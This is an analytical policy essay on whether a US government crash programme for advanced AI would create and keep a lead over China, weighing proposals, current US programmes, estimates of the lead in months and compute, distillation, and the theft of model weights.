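# A National Crash Programme for Advanced AI: Would the Lead Last, and Would It Be Stable?

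## What a crash programme is and the argument for one

A crash programme is an urgent, heavily funded, government-led effort to reach a technology before a rival does. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, through which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Since 2024 some American officials and writers have called for a similar effort in artificial intelligence, with China as the rival, and the White House has used the same comparison for a programme of its own. The proposals differ considerably in what the government would do, but they rest on much the same argument, that advanced AI will bring so much power that the United States must have it first.

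Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Building either requires compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. In practice, this means huge buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model without paying to train it. A capability lead is how far ahead one side's best AI is, measured in months, compute or what the systems can do.

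Official American usage is looser than this. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part of that definition describes superintelligence. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. An American agency with "Super Intelligence" in its name may therefore deal only with ordinary AI such as chatbots.

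### Four kinds of government effort

People use "a Manhattan Project for AI" for at least four different things.

- **Funding science with AI.** The government pays for researchers to use AI on problems in physics, biology or energy. Better AI may come out of it, but the goal is better science.
- **Coordinating private companies.** The companies stay separate and go on competing. Officials share intelligence with them, ask for information, place orders and clear obstacles.
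- **Merging the companies under the state.** Researchers and compute from several companies go into one effort that answers to the government, whoever owns the shares.
- **A secret state project.** The government builds the system itself and hides the work from the public and most of the legislature.

Much of the case for racing depends on powers that only a merger of the companies or a state project would give. A government that merely coordinates the companies cannot pool their chips, move their researchers to a guarded site or decide when to halt a training run.

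### The proposals

The best-known argument for a merger came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he presents the merger mainly as a forecast. He predicts that a jump in AI capabilities will alarm officials, and that some form of government AGI project will be running by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location.

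A crash programme need not mean nationalisation. Aschenbrenner's model is the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government. That would be unusually private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner thinks the Project should avoid that mistake, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. The Project would be a merger under the state, with the research itself protected by the security of a weapons laboratory.

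Five months later the idea had an official body behind it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to watch the security side of trade with China, made 32 recommendations in November 2024. All 12 members approved the report, and first on the list was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Two provisions gave it some substance:

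- Congress would give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. A company that can count on several years of government orders can build for them in advance.
- The secretary of defense would give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the top grade in the system that ranks defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders ahead of all others, so an AI data centre could go to the front of the queue for, say, electrical transformers.

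The recommendation does not settle who would run the programme, who would own the resulting model, or whether the companies would merge. Reuters noted at the time that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment strategies. CSIS, a Washington think tank, interpreted the proposal in *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* as a centralised, state-led effort that coordinates private initiatives. That seems right, since the proposal combines the goal of a crash programme with mechanisms for coordinating private work and wartime purchasing powers. It was also an awkward fit politically, because the administration and Congress wanted to outcompete China but also to leave the industry largely alone (Axios, 2025).

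A year later, the Commission's top recommendation was a single agency for export controls and sanctions. According to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the Commission put another priority recommendation, on the technology race including AI, in a classified annex. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it still recommends the AGI project.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the product of a year's work on how to set up and protect a national project, puts more weight on secrecy and security. It starts from the claim that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and argues that the stakes are too high to let this continue. Its proposal is closer to the state-run end of the range than the Commission's.

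The main rival proposal is for a large national effort modelled on the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon, rather than on the wartime Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, make this proposal in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). By their figures, each programme cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, or around $100 billion today. But the Manhattan Project was a classified military effort to build one device, while Apollo was a public, civilian programme that produced technology with many uses.

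Their programme would fund the spread of AI through the economy, including local offices to help small businesses adopt it, modelled on the agricultural extension service. It would also pay for civilian applications, technical approaches that companies neglect, safety and security research, shared data and power plants. Diplomacy would accompany the spending, to keep the contest with China from escalating. In the terms above, this is funding and coordination on a very large scale. Chessen and Martell still want the most expensive models protected from theft as national assets, but they don't resolve how an open programme would keep its weights closed.

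### What exists at the end of 2026

The programme that most resembles the slogan is the Genesis Mission. Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission*, called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its operative sections are more modest and concern the use of AI in science. The Department of Energy is to build a platform that joins its supercomputers and federal scientific datasets, train scientific models on them, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to seek to show the platform working on one of them. The order does not mention AGI and provides no new money, since the work is subject to available appropriations. The Department of Energy (2025) aims to double the productivity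 and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

The Super Intelligence Force has the smaller job, which is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. The report is therefore due in February 2027, though Hindustan Times notes in *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* that the work could run longer or pass to an agency. Trump announced the force, which Clayton chairs, on October 4, 2026, a few days after leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, as Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express in *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that industry would remain the primary vehicle for managing risk.

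The Force's charter does raise the possibility of firmer rules. The Force is to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards, according to *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Force had started work and was telling laboratories to report incidents. These measures all coordinate private companies, as does the June 2026 order that asked some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release. That order was a scaled-back version of an earlier draft, according to the editors in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026).

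An even newer body, the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, became public on November 5, 2026. *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, in National Law Review, describes its job as organising criminal and civil enforcement and protecting American AI from misuse, including by foreign states. The task force coordinates prosecutors and does not build AI.

The United States has no publicly known crash programme for AGI, though a secret one would be designed to leave little trace. Private companies are racing to build AGI instead. Aschenbrenner could still be right, since he expects a merged project between late 2026 and 2028, but neither the Force nor Genesis is a step towards such a merger.

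### The case for racing, premise by premise

Advocates seldom set the argument out in steps. It needs five:

1. The programme reaches advanced AI well before any rival.
2. The lead lasts.
3. The lead converts into decisive power.
4. Rivals do not stop it.
5. The winner controls the system and uses the power well.

Computing power is the best reason to expect an American programme to arrive first. In its November 2026 report, summarised by UA.News in *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the Commission found that the gap with China in available computing power remains significant, mostly because of American export restrictions on advanced chips. A merger would add to that advantage by pooling the computing power that companies now hold separately. Aschenbrenner wants the best scientists together, every available chip in use and the largest data centres on American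 soil. Competing companies are unlikely to arrange that by themselves. But Chessen and Martell warn that the United States might lose a contest to build power plants and data centres, since China has been adding generating capacity much faster.

The argument that the lead would last rests mostly on preventing theft. If a spy steals the weights, a lead that cost hundreds of billions of dollars disappears almost at once. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could protect the weights if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its first priority. Adequate security would require intensive vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of data centres, and only a government can provide some of it. Aschenbrenner thinks the need for this security is nearly enough on its own to justify the Project. Proponents also hope that AI that automates AI research would widen a lead faster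 than rivals could close it. The American atomic monopoly is a discouraging precedent, because it ended after four years despite wartime secrecy.

"Decisive power" in the third premise means a decisive strategic advantage: enough superiority to secure one's preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position. Advocates argue that if superintelligent systems compress a century of technical progress into a few years, a side that is months ahead may have weapons and defences that the other side cannot yet understand. Aschenbrenner expects the entire American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters, more mildly, that countries which first exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Such a shift is much less than a decisive advantage, and the case for a crash programme needs the stronger claim.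 Chessen and Martell reject that claim, calling the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. They think power will go to the country that applies AI most widely.

Rivals who believed the third premise would have strong reason to interfere, so the fourth needs an explanation of why they would not or could not. Aschenbrenner proposes that the government guard the data centres against sabotage and outright attack. It would also offer other countries, including dictatorships, a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence against them offensively. In return, they would give up their own projects. He models this on the nuclear bargain of the 1950s and 1960s, in which states without the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power. This is the least developed part of the case. The offer works only if Beijing believes a promise from a country that would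 soon be strong enough to break it.

The advocates' best argument about control and good use starts from the premise that someone will command the first superintelligence. Aschenbrenner would rather it were an elected government, with courts, a legislature and officers who refuse illegal orders, than an unelected chief executive. A single project could also slow down for safety when several competing companies could not. Aschenbrenner admits he has no confidence that a government project would make such decisions competently, but he thinks the alternative looks worse.

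Each premise depends on the earlier ones, so the doubts accumulate. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, should give the whole chain about 33 percent. At 90 percent each, the figure is about 59 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real probabilities, but they show how a person can find every premise plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

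### The fallback: losing would be worse

Most advocates answer that arithmetic by arguing that the race only has to go better than letting China win. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese global dominance, as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Clayton said on taking the job that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would make the other risks easier to address.

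This is a serious argument, and it is easier to judge with its parts separated. Let *q* be the amount by which racing lowers the chance of a Chinese victory, and *L* the harm such a victory would do. Let *r* be the amount by which racing raises the chance of some other disaster, such as a war or an AI system that escapes human control, and *C* the harm of that. Racing is then the better choice when

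*q* × *L* > *r* × *C*

Advocates tend to focus on *L*, which they estimate to be very high. But *q* matters just as much, and it can be negative. If American weights are easy to steal, China gets a better model from an American sprint sooner than it could have built one itself. Aschenbrenner makes this point about the private companies, saying their work "might as well be" going straight to the Chinese Communist Party.

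The fallback also depends on some of the premises it was meant to avoid. If a lead in AI does not last, a Chinese lead would not last either, and a country that came second would recover. If a lead does not bring decisive power, it would not bring China decisive power either. Doubting the second or third premise is therefore a reason to worry less about losing as well as to expect less from winning.

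People who present the choice as "race or lose" leave out an Apollo-style programme, better security for the existing companies, and an agreement with China to go slower. They also assume that China is running the same race, but Transformer reports evidence that this American account misreads Chinese priorities. The same article points out that the account suits companies seeking government contracts and lighter regulation. That is a reason to check the companies' claims about China, though the claims may still be true.

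### Where the Manhattan Project comparison breaks down

The comparison with the atomic bomb project describes fairly well how governments come to act, but it is a much weaker guide to organising the work. Einstein warned Roosevelt about the bomb in a 1939 letter, and Roosevelt first responded by setting up a committee. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for about $6,000 in research money, and the full effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government to neglect AI for a long time too, and then to act suddenly.

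The most obvious difference is ownership. The federal government paid for the bomb and owned it. Poneman (2024), a former deputy secretary of energy, stressed in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are private. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that only the President can order a nuclear launch, whereas the heads of a few companies decide when to release an AI model. She grants that the comparison usefully draws attention to the danger of leaving so much to one person.

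The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that private ownership makes the AI race a fundamentally different enterprise from the Manhattan Project. The political economy is different, because the AI race runs on private fortunes, junk bonds and financial engineering. Washington could have wound down the Manhattan Project without causing a stock market crash. In the Arabic version of the newspaper column behind that essay, *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, Tooze adds that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for limits on the pace of development, people immediately suspected them of protecting their market position.

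The point about ownership is a weaker objection to Aschenbrenner's joint venture, which assumes private companies would be involved from the start, than to a new Los Alamos. Even so, a joint venture would have shareholders and lenders who expect it to sell products, which the Manhattan Project did not. If the government wanted to pause the work for safety, it would have to pause a large part of the economy too.

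Unlike a bomb, AI is also useful for nearly everything. The Manhattan Project could lock its product away because nobody outside the armed forces wanted it. AI companies make money by releasing models to the public, and Gibbons cites the view that the nuclear field has nothing comparable to such a release. A state that locked up its best models would give up much of the economic benefit it was racing for. If it kept selling them, rivals could study them and train their own models on the outputs.

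Finally, the Manhattan Project had a clear test of success. When a bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, everyone present knew that it worked. AGI has no equivalent test. Capabilities arrive unevenly, so a model can be far better than experts at one task and unreliable at the next, and definitions of AGI differ on how much capability is enough. By the Commission's wording, the programme would be finished when its systems surpassed the sharpest human minds at every task, but they would be powerful enough to alarm a rival long before then.

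## How large the lead is and how far a government could extend it

The United States would start a crash programme already in the lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American developers have made every model at the top of that index since 2023, and up to the end of 2025 the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Whether seven months is a large lead depends on how fast the field is moving and how one defines a lead.

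### Three measures of a lead

A lead in months is how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best model is now. A lead in compute is the ratio of the leader's processing capacity to the follower's, such as ten to one. A lead in capability is a difference in what their systems can do, such as how well they score on a test, how long a task they can finish, or whether they can do a particular job.

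These measures can differ widely. The American company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking four months later. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 120 times as many arithmetic operations. Yet Grok 4 scored 147 on the index and Kimi K2 Thinking 145, with overlapping margins of error. xAI therefore had a very large lead in compute, a few months' lead in time and hardly any lead in capability. Epoch marks its compute figure for Grok 4 as speculative, but even if that figure is ten times too high, Grok 4 still took about 12 times as much compute to train.

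Each month of lead also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. A follower that stays seven months behind is therefore further behind in capability now than in 2023.

A lead measured in months also shows only how long ago the leader passed the follower's present position, which may be very different from the time the follower needs to catch up. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same score of 51 that much earlier. By June, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

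### The gap in months

Epoch AI calculates how far Chinese models lag behind American ones on each date. It takes the best Chinese score at that point and finds the last time the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag has varied between four and 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

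Most newer estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones that companies sell as a service. This is a rough stand-in for China against the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. The gap seems to have narrowed in 2026:

- Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January.
- Britain's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
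- Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates 4.4 months, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It compares the length of task, in human working time, that models complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models.
- The newsletter Interconnects judged that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 had cut the gap from six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

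Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, produced another estimate of the gap in December 2026, which HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises. Raschka uses a single version of an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to keep scores comparable across years. The method compares the date each open model's weights became public with the date of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, and most of the others were between two and six months behind. The list includes American open models, such as Amazon's Ergo at 175 days, so it doesn't measure China's lag alone.

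Raschka's method also measures each follower's lag on the day of its release, when the lag is smallest. Between releases, the lag grows by a day every day. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the model it had matched, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368 points against Kimi's 337. Epoch's daily average for China includes these periods between releases, so it should be higher than Raschka's figure.

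There is a better reason to think that the shorter estimates understate the followers' lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably more accurate.

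### What a 2.7 percent gap means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent, with 1,503 points to 1,464 on Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess.

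A percentage of a rating means very little, because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. The 39-point difference is more informative. Under the usual chess formula, it means voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. It also represents roughly five months of progress, since the top American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. Stanford's finding that the gap has closed is therefore much the same as finding a lag of four to seven months.

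The real difference could still be larger than the ratings suggest. Voters can only reward differences they notice, and many everyday questions are too easy to show which of two good models is better. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers gain points by adapting to the platform. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its July 2026 launch, but that a joint American and British assessment found it significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

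Small differences in reliability also compound over long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 98 percent. If a task has 100 steps and every step has to go right, the first model succeeds 37 percent of the time and the second 13 percent.

Conversely, a clear lead on a benchmark sometimes makes little practical difference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. An employer who needs that standard gains nothing yet from the leader's extra points. Once two models are both good enough for a job, the better one may have an advantage only on harder jobs. The analyst firm RedMonk makes this argument for open models, which it thinks became good enough for practical use between April and July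 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

### From compute to months

The gap in compute is far wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

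Epoch got this figure from satellite images. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the number and size of the cooling units show how much heat the buildings can shed, and therefore how much electricity the chips can use. Huawei's chip sales suggest which chips are inside. The cooling could support 286 megawatts once all four buildings are running, which is reasonably consistent with a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators.

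Such a deficit converts into months if one knows how fast the leader's compute is growing. Where *s* is the follower's share of the leader's compute and *g* is the factor by which the leader's compute grows each year,

months behind = 12 × ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*)

With a 7 percent share and fivefold annual growth, the follower is about 20 months behind. But single sites have grown more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the follower is 27 months behind. The historical gap is similar. The largest site in the world had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and Horinger reached that level two years later.

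However, two sites are a poor guide to how the countries compare, and China's best models may well be trained elsewhere. National comparisons vary widely depending on the measure. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) reports the power capacity of each country's data centres, and Heffernan gives Goldman Sachs's forecast of spending by the largest cloud companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's compute for training AI, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

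| Comparison | United States | China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power | 56 GW | 24 GW | 43% |
| Capital spending in 2026 by the largest cloud companies | $764 billion | $102 billion | 13% |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, in H100-equivalents | about 1.2 million | 81,000 | 7% |
| Compute for training AI (ratio) | 16 | 1 | 6% |

China looks closest to the United States on electrical power, but that measure includes ordinary servers and doesn't account for how powerful the chips are. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of electricity as Huawei's, according to Xataka. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that much American anxiety about China comes from mistaking resources for useful capabilities in this way.

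Training compute is the most relevant row, and it is close to the single-site figure. A national comparison therefore doesn't explain why the Institute observes a lag of only 6.5 months when, on hardware alone, Chinese models should be about two years behind.

One explanation is that training methods improve along with the hardware. A Chinese laboratory with as much compute as an American one had in 2024 can use newer methods. Heffernan reports the Institute's estimate that a sixteenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of only about 13 months. For that to be true, hardware and methods together must make training about 13 times as effective each year. If hardware contributes a factor of three to five, better methods account for the rest, and both countries learn most of them.

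The other half of the difference is copying. Epoch AI says a laboratory with less compute can keep up by making its own improvements faster, replicating the leader's, or training on the output of the leader's models. The Institute credits this last method, distillation, with closing about half of the 13-month gap. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives nearly the same numbers but attributes the effect to everything a laboratory gains by following closely, including proven techniques, published ideas and theft.

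### Models that nobody outside has seen, and models in use

All the lags above compare models that the public can use. Developers finish a model some time before they release it, and a secret government project might never release one at all. The true lead is therefore

true lead = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If publicly released Chinese models trail American ones by six months, but American companies hold their models for four months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for one, the true lead is nine months. ChinaTalk argues that longer delays by American companies would probably sustain the true lead and might widen it, since Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to learn from. A crash programme that kept its best model secret could gain in the same way, but neither Congress nor a rival could then use public benchmarks to tell how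 far ahead it was.

A country can also lead in models without leading in their use. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats compute, models and applications separately, and predicts that China will do best in applications because it already leads the United States in most advanced manufacturing. On that view, American models that are a year or two ahead may matter less than Chinese ones already used in robots, drones and factories.

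The evidence on use is mixed. Chinese models' share of the text that businesses process through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026, according to @IT. But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and low prices and open weights make Chinese models attractive there. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures also track the popularity of Chinese products rather than the use of AI in China, since an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers adds to American use of AI.

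Chessen and Martell expect power to go to the country that applies AI most widely, so on their view a lead in using AI matters most. A project to build the single best model would do little directly to extend that lead.

### Epoch's estimate of an AI Manhattan Project

Berg and Ho (2025) made the most careful public estimate of what a crash programme could do with compute. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, they estimate in four steps how large a training run the American government could manage by the end of 2027 if it pooled private AI resources and spent on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

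1. Berg and Ho assume three years of spending at 0.8 percent of GDP, or about $244 billion a year. NASA's budget reached that share at the height of Apollo, and it is twice the Manhattan Project's.
2. They assume that 80 percent of the money buys hardware and that each dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year. A 100-day run, with the chips working at 40 percent of their top speed, then performs 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. As a check, they project how many Nvidia chips the United States would have anyway. They get the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹.
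3. Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired power in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to move the project to the front of the queue.
4. The headline result is a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's and 500 times the largest up to mid-2025. At the usual fourfold growth a year, the industry would reach that size around the end of the decade. Hence the claim of a two-year acceleration.

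Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. It comes to about 270 watts per H100-equivalent, whereas their own figure for a current server is nearly 1,300 watts per chip. Their assumption that hardware becomes 40 percent more efficient each year explains part of the difference. They also seem to have cut the power in proportion to the chips' 40 percent utilisation, but a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of electricity. Without the cut for utilisation, the project would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the new gas-fired capacity they were counting on. Power could then be a serious obstacle, although they thought it would not be.

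Extra money also accounts for less of the estimated acceleration than the comparison with Apollo suggests. Berg and Ho point out that American companies were already on course to spend roughly $244 billion a year on Nvidia's hardware. Most of the acceleration comes from concentrating compute. Putting it all under one organisation would multiply the largest project's share by four or five, which would save about a year. Much of the other year saved seems to come from using nearly every chip for a single training run, when companies would use many of them to run experiments and serve customers.

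Even if the estimate is right, two years of extra compute would add only about 13 months of capability. This figure uses the Institute for Progress's conversion and assumes that compute grows fourfold each year, or 16-fold over two years. By the same conversion, pooling alone would add about seven months, which would still double the current lead.

It is also hard to jump straight to a run 500 times larger than any before it. Developers normally do a series of smaller runs first to find out what breaks, and these take time whatever the budget. Berg and Ho suggest this is one reason GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and much more human effort than expected. They don't estimate how much of the two years such delays would use.

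### What public money would add now

Private spending has since overtaken the sums in that estimate. Goldman Sachs's $764 billion figure for 2026 covers Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. It is about 2.5 percent of the GDP figure that Berg and Ho used, or three times Apollo's peak share and six times the Manhattan Project's. Some of the money pays for things other than AI, but the industry is already spending on the scale of a wartime programme without the government.

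An Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion on top of this would raise the total by 32 percent. If the whole sum became extra computing capacity, which is a generous assumption, the formula above gives a gain of less than three months, with capacity growing 3.3-fold a year. A budget the size of the Manhattan Project's would gain about six weeks. Even matching the entire industry dollar for dollar would gain only seven months, because the largest sites already double in size in that time. These gains are in months of hardware growth, and the corresponding gains in capability would be about half as large.

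The true gain would be smaller still, because demand for AI chips exceeds supply. A sudden federal order would partly push up prices and partly take chips that companies were about to buy.

A government could try to help one laboratory rather than the whole industry. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or close to $40 billion a year. A state laboratory with $244 billion would have six times as much. But a large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build in the United States, according to Világgazdaság, and Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year. If that pace continued, Anthropic would be spending eight to 16 times its current rate by the time the state laboratory's data centres opened. To get ahead quickly, the government would have to take over existing data centres.

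The American government could add more usable compute by speeding up permits and grid connections than by providing a large subsidy, if the power shortage is anywhere near as bad as Morgan Stanley expects. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that the bank expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short by 2028, nearly as much as the 56 gigawatts they have now. Companies can buy turbines, but they can't issue themselves permits or move up the queue for a grid connection. China has plenty of power at its main sites and typically finishes a data centre in 12 to 18 months.

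None of this requires a crash programme, though, because officials can approve power plants and transmission lines for companies that remain separate competitors.

### What a merger would gain and cost

Pooled compute is the large gain that only a crash programme offers, and it is worth perhaps seven months of capability. In March 2026 the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on Arena, so four companies had each paid to train a very similar model. A merged laboratory could instead train one much larger model, using the best methods from all four.

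Pooling would be harder in practice than adding up the chips. Google's processors and Nvidia's need different software, and a training system that works well on one takes time to move to the other. The largest sites belong to several companies and are far apart, whereas Berg and Ho based their power estimate on a single location. The same chips also run AI services for hundreds of millions of people. A 100-day run on most of the country's compute would interrupt those services and the revenue that pays for new chips.

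Losing staff could be a bigger problem. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours. Many of them work in the United States, and a guarded project with intensive vetting would lose some of them, perhaps to laboratories in China.

Having separate laboratories also reduces the risk from any one method failing. If one company's method fails, another company using a different method is a few weeks behind it. A single project could try several methods at once, but it would then have to divide its compute among them again.

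A merger extends the lead only if pooling speeds up the work by more than the merger delays it. If pooling gains seven months, but reorganisation, new security rules and lost staff set the work back by eight, the American lead over China shrinks by a month. If the merged laboratory kept releasing its models and Chinese companies kept copying them, pooling would gain only three or four months, because copying now lets those companies recover about half of the American advantage in compute. The case for a merger depends heavily on how long it would disrupt the research, and there is no good estimate of that for a merger on this scale.

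Anthropic argues that tighter export controls and action against distillation could instead secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both, but the Institute for Progress's figures support the lower end of that range. If copying is the reason the lead is 6.5 months rather than 13, stopping it would gain about as much as pooling all the country's compute, without merging the companies.

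## How a lead is lost

Distillation is only one way a follower can catch up, and the damage depends on what the leader loses. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) distinguish the finished model from the methods used to produce it. A thief who copies the weights can run and adapt the model immediately, while one who learns a new training method still has to train a model but can reuse the method in every later one.

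Suppose a follower steals the leader's best model and then goes back to its own research, which advances at 70 percent of the leader's pace. The gap is zero on the day of the theft, 3.6 months a year later and 7.2 months after two years. If the follower also steals the methods and its pace rises to 90 percent, the gap after two years is only 2.4 months. With *v* as the follower's pace relative to the leader's and *t* as the months since the theft,

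gap = (1 − *v*) × *t*

Losing a model to a rival sets the gap to zero once, but if the rival learns how to build the next model, *v* rises and the lead may never recover.

### Theft of the weights

The fastest way to lose a lead is through theft. The weights of a leading model fill a file of several terabytes, which anyone with unrestricted access can easily copy. RAND (2024), in a study led by Sella Nevo, listed 38 ways to get that access, from exploiting unpatched software and bribing employees to staging an armed break-in. To use the model, a thief also needs chips to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

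The study also set out five security levels, which laboratories and governments now use as a common scale. Each level describes the strongest kind of attack a system should withstand.

| Level | Attack | Attackers' resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
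| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money than the SL3 row suggests, but they start with access.

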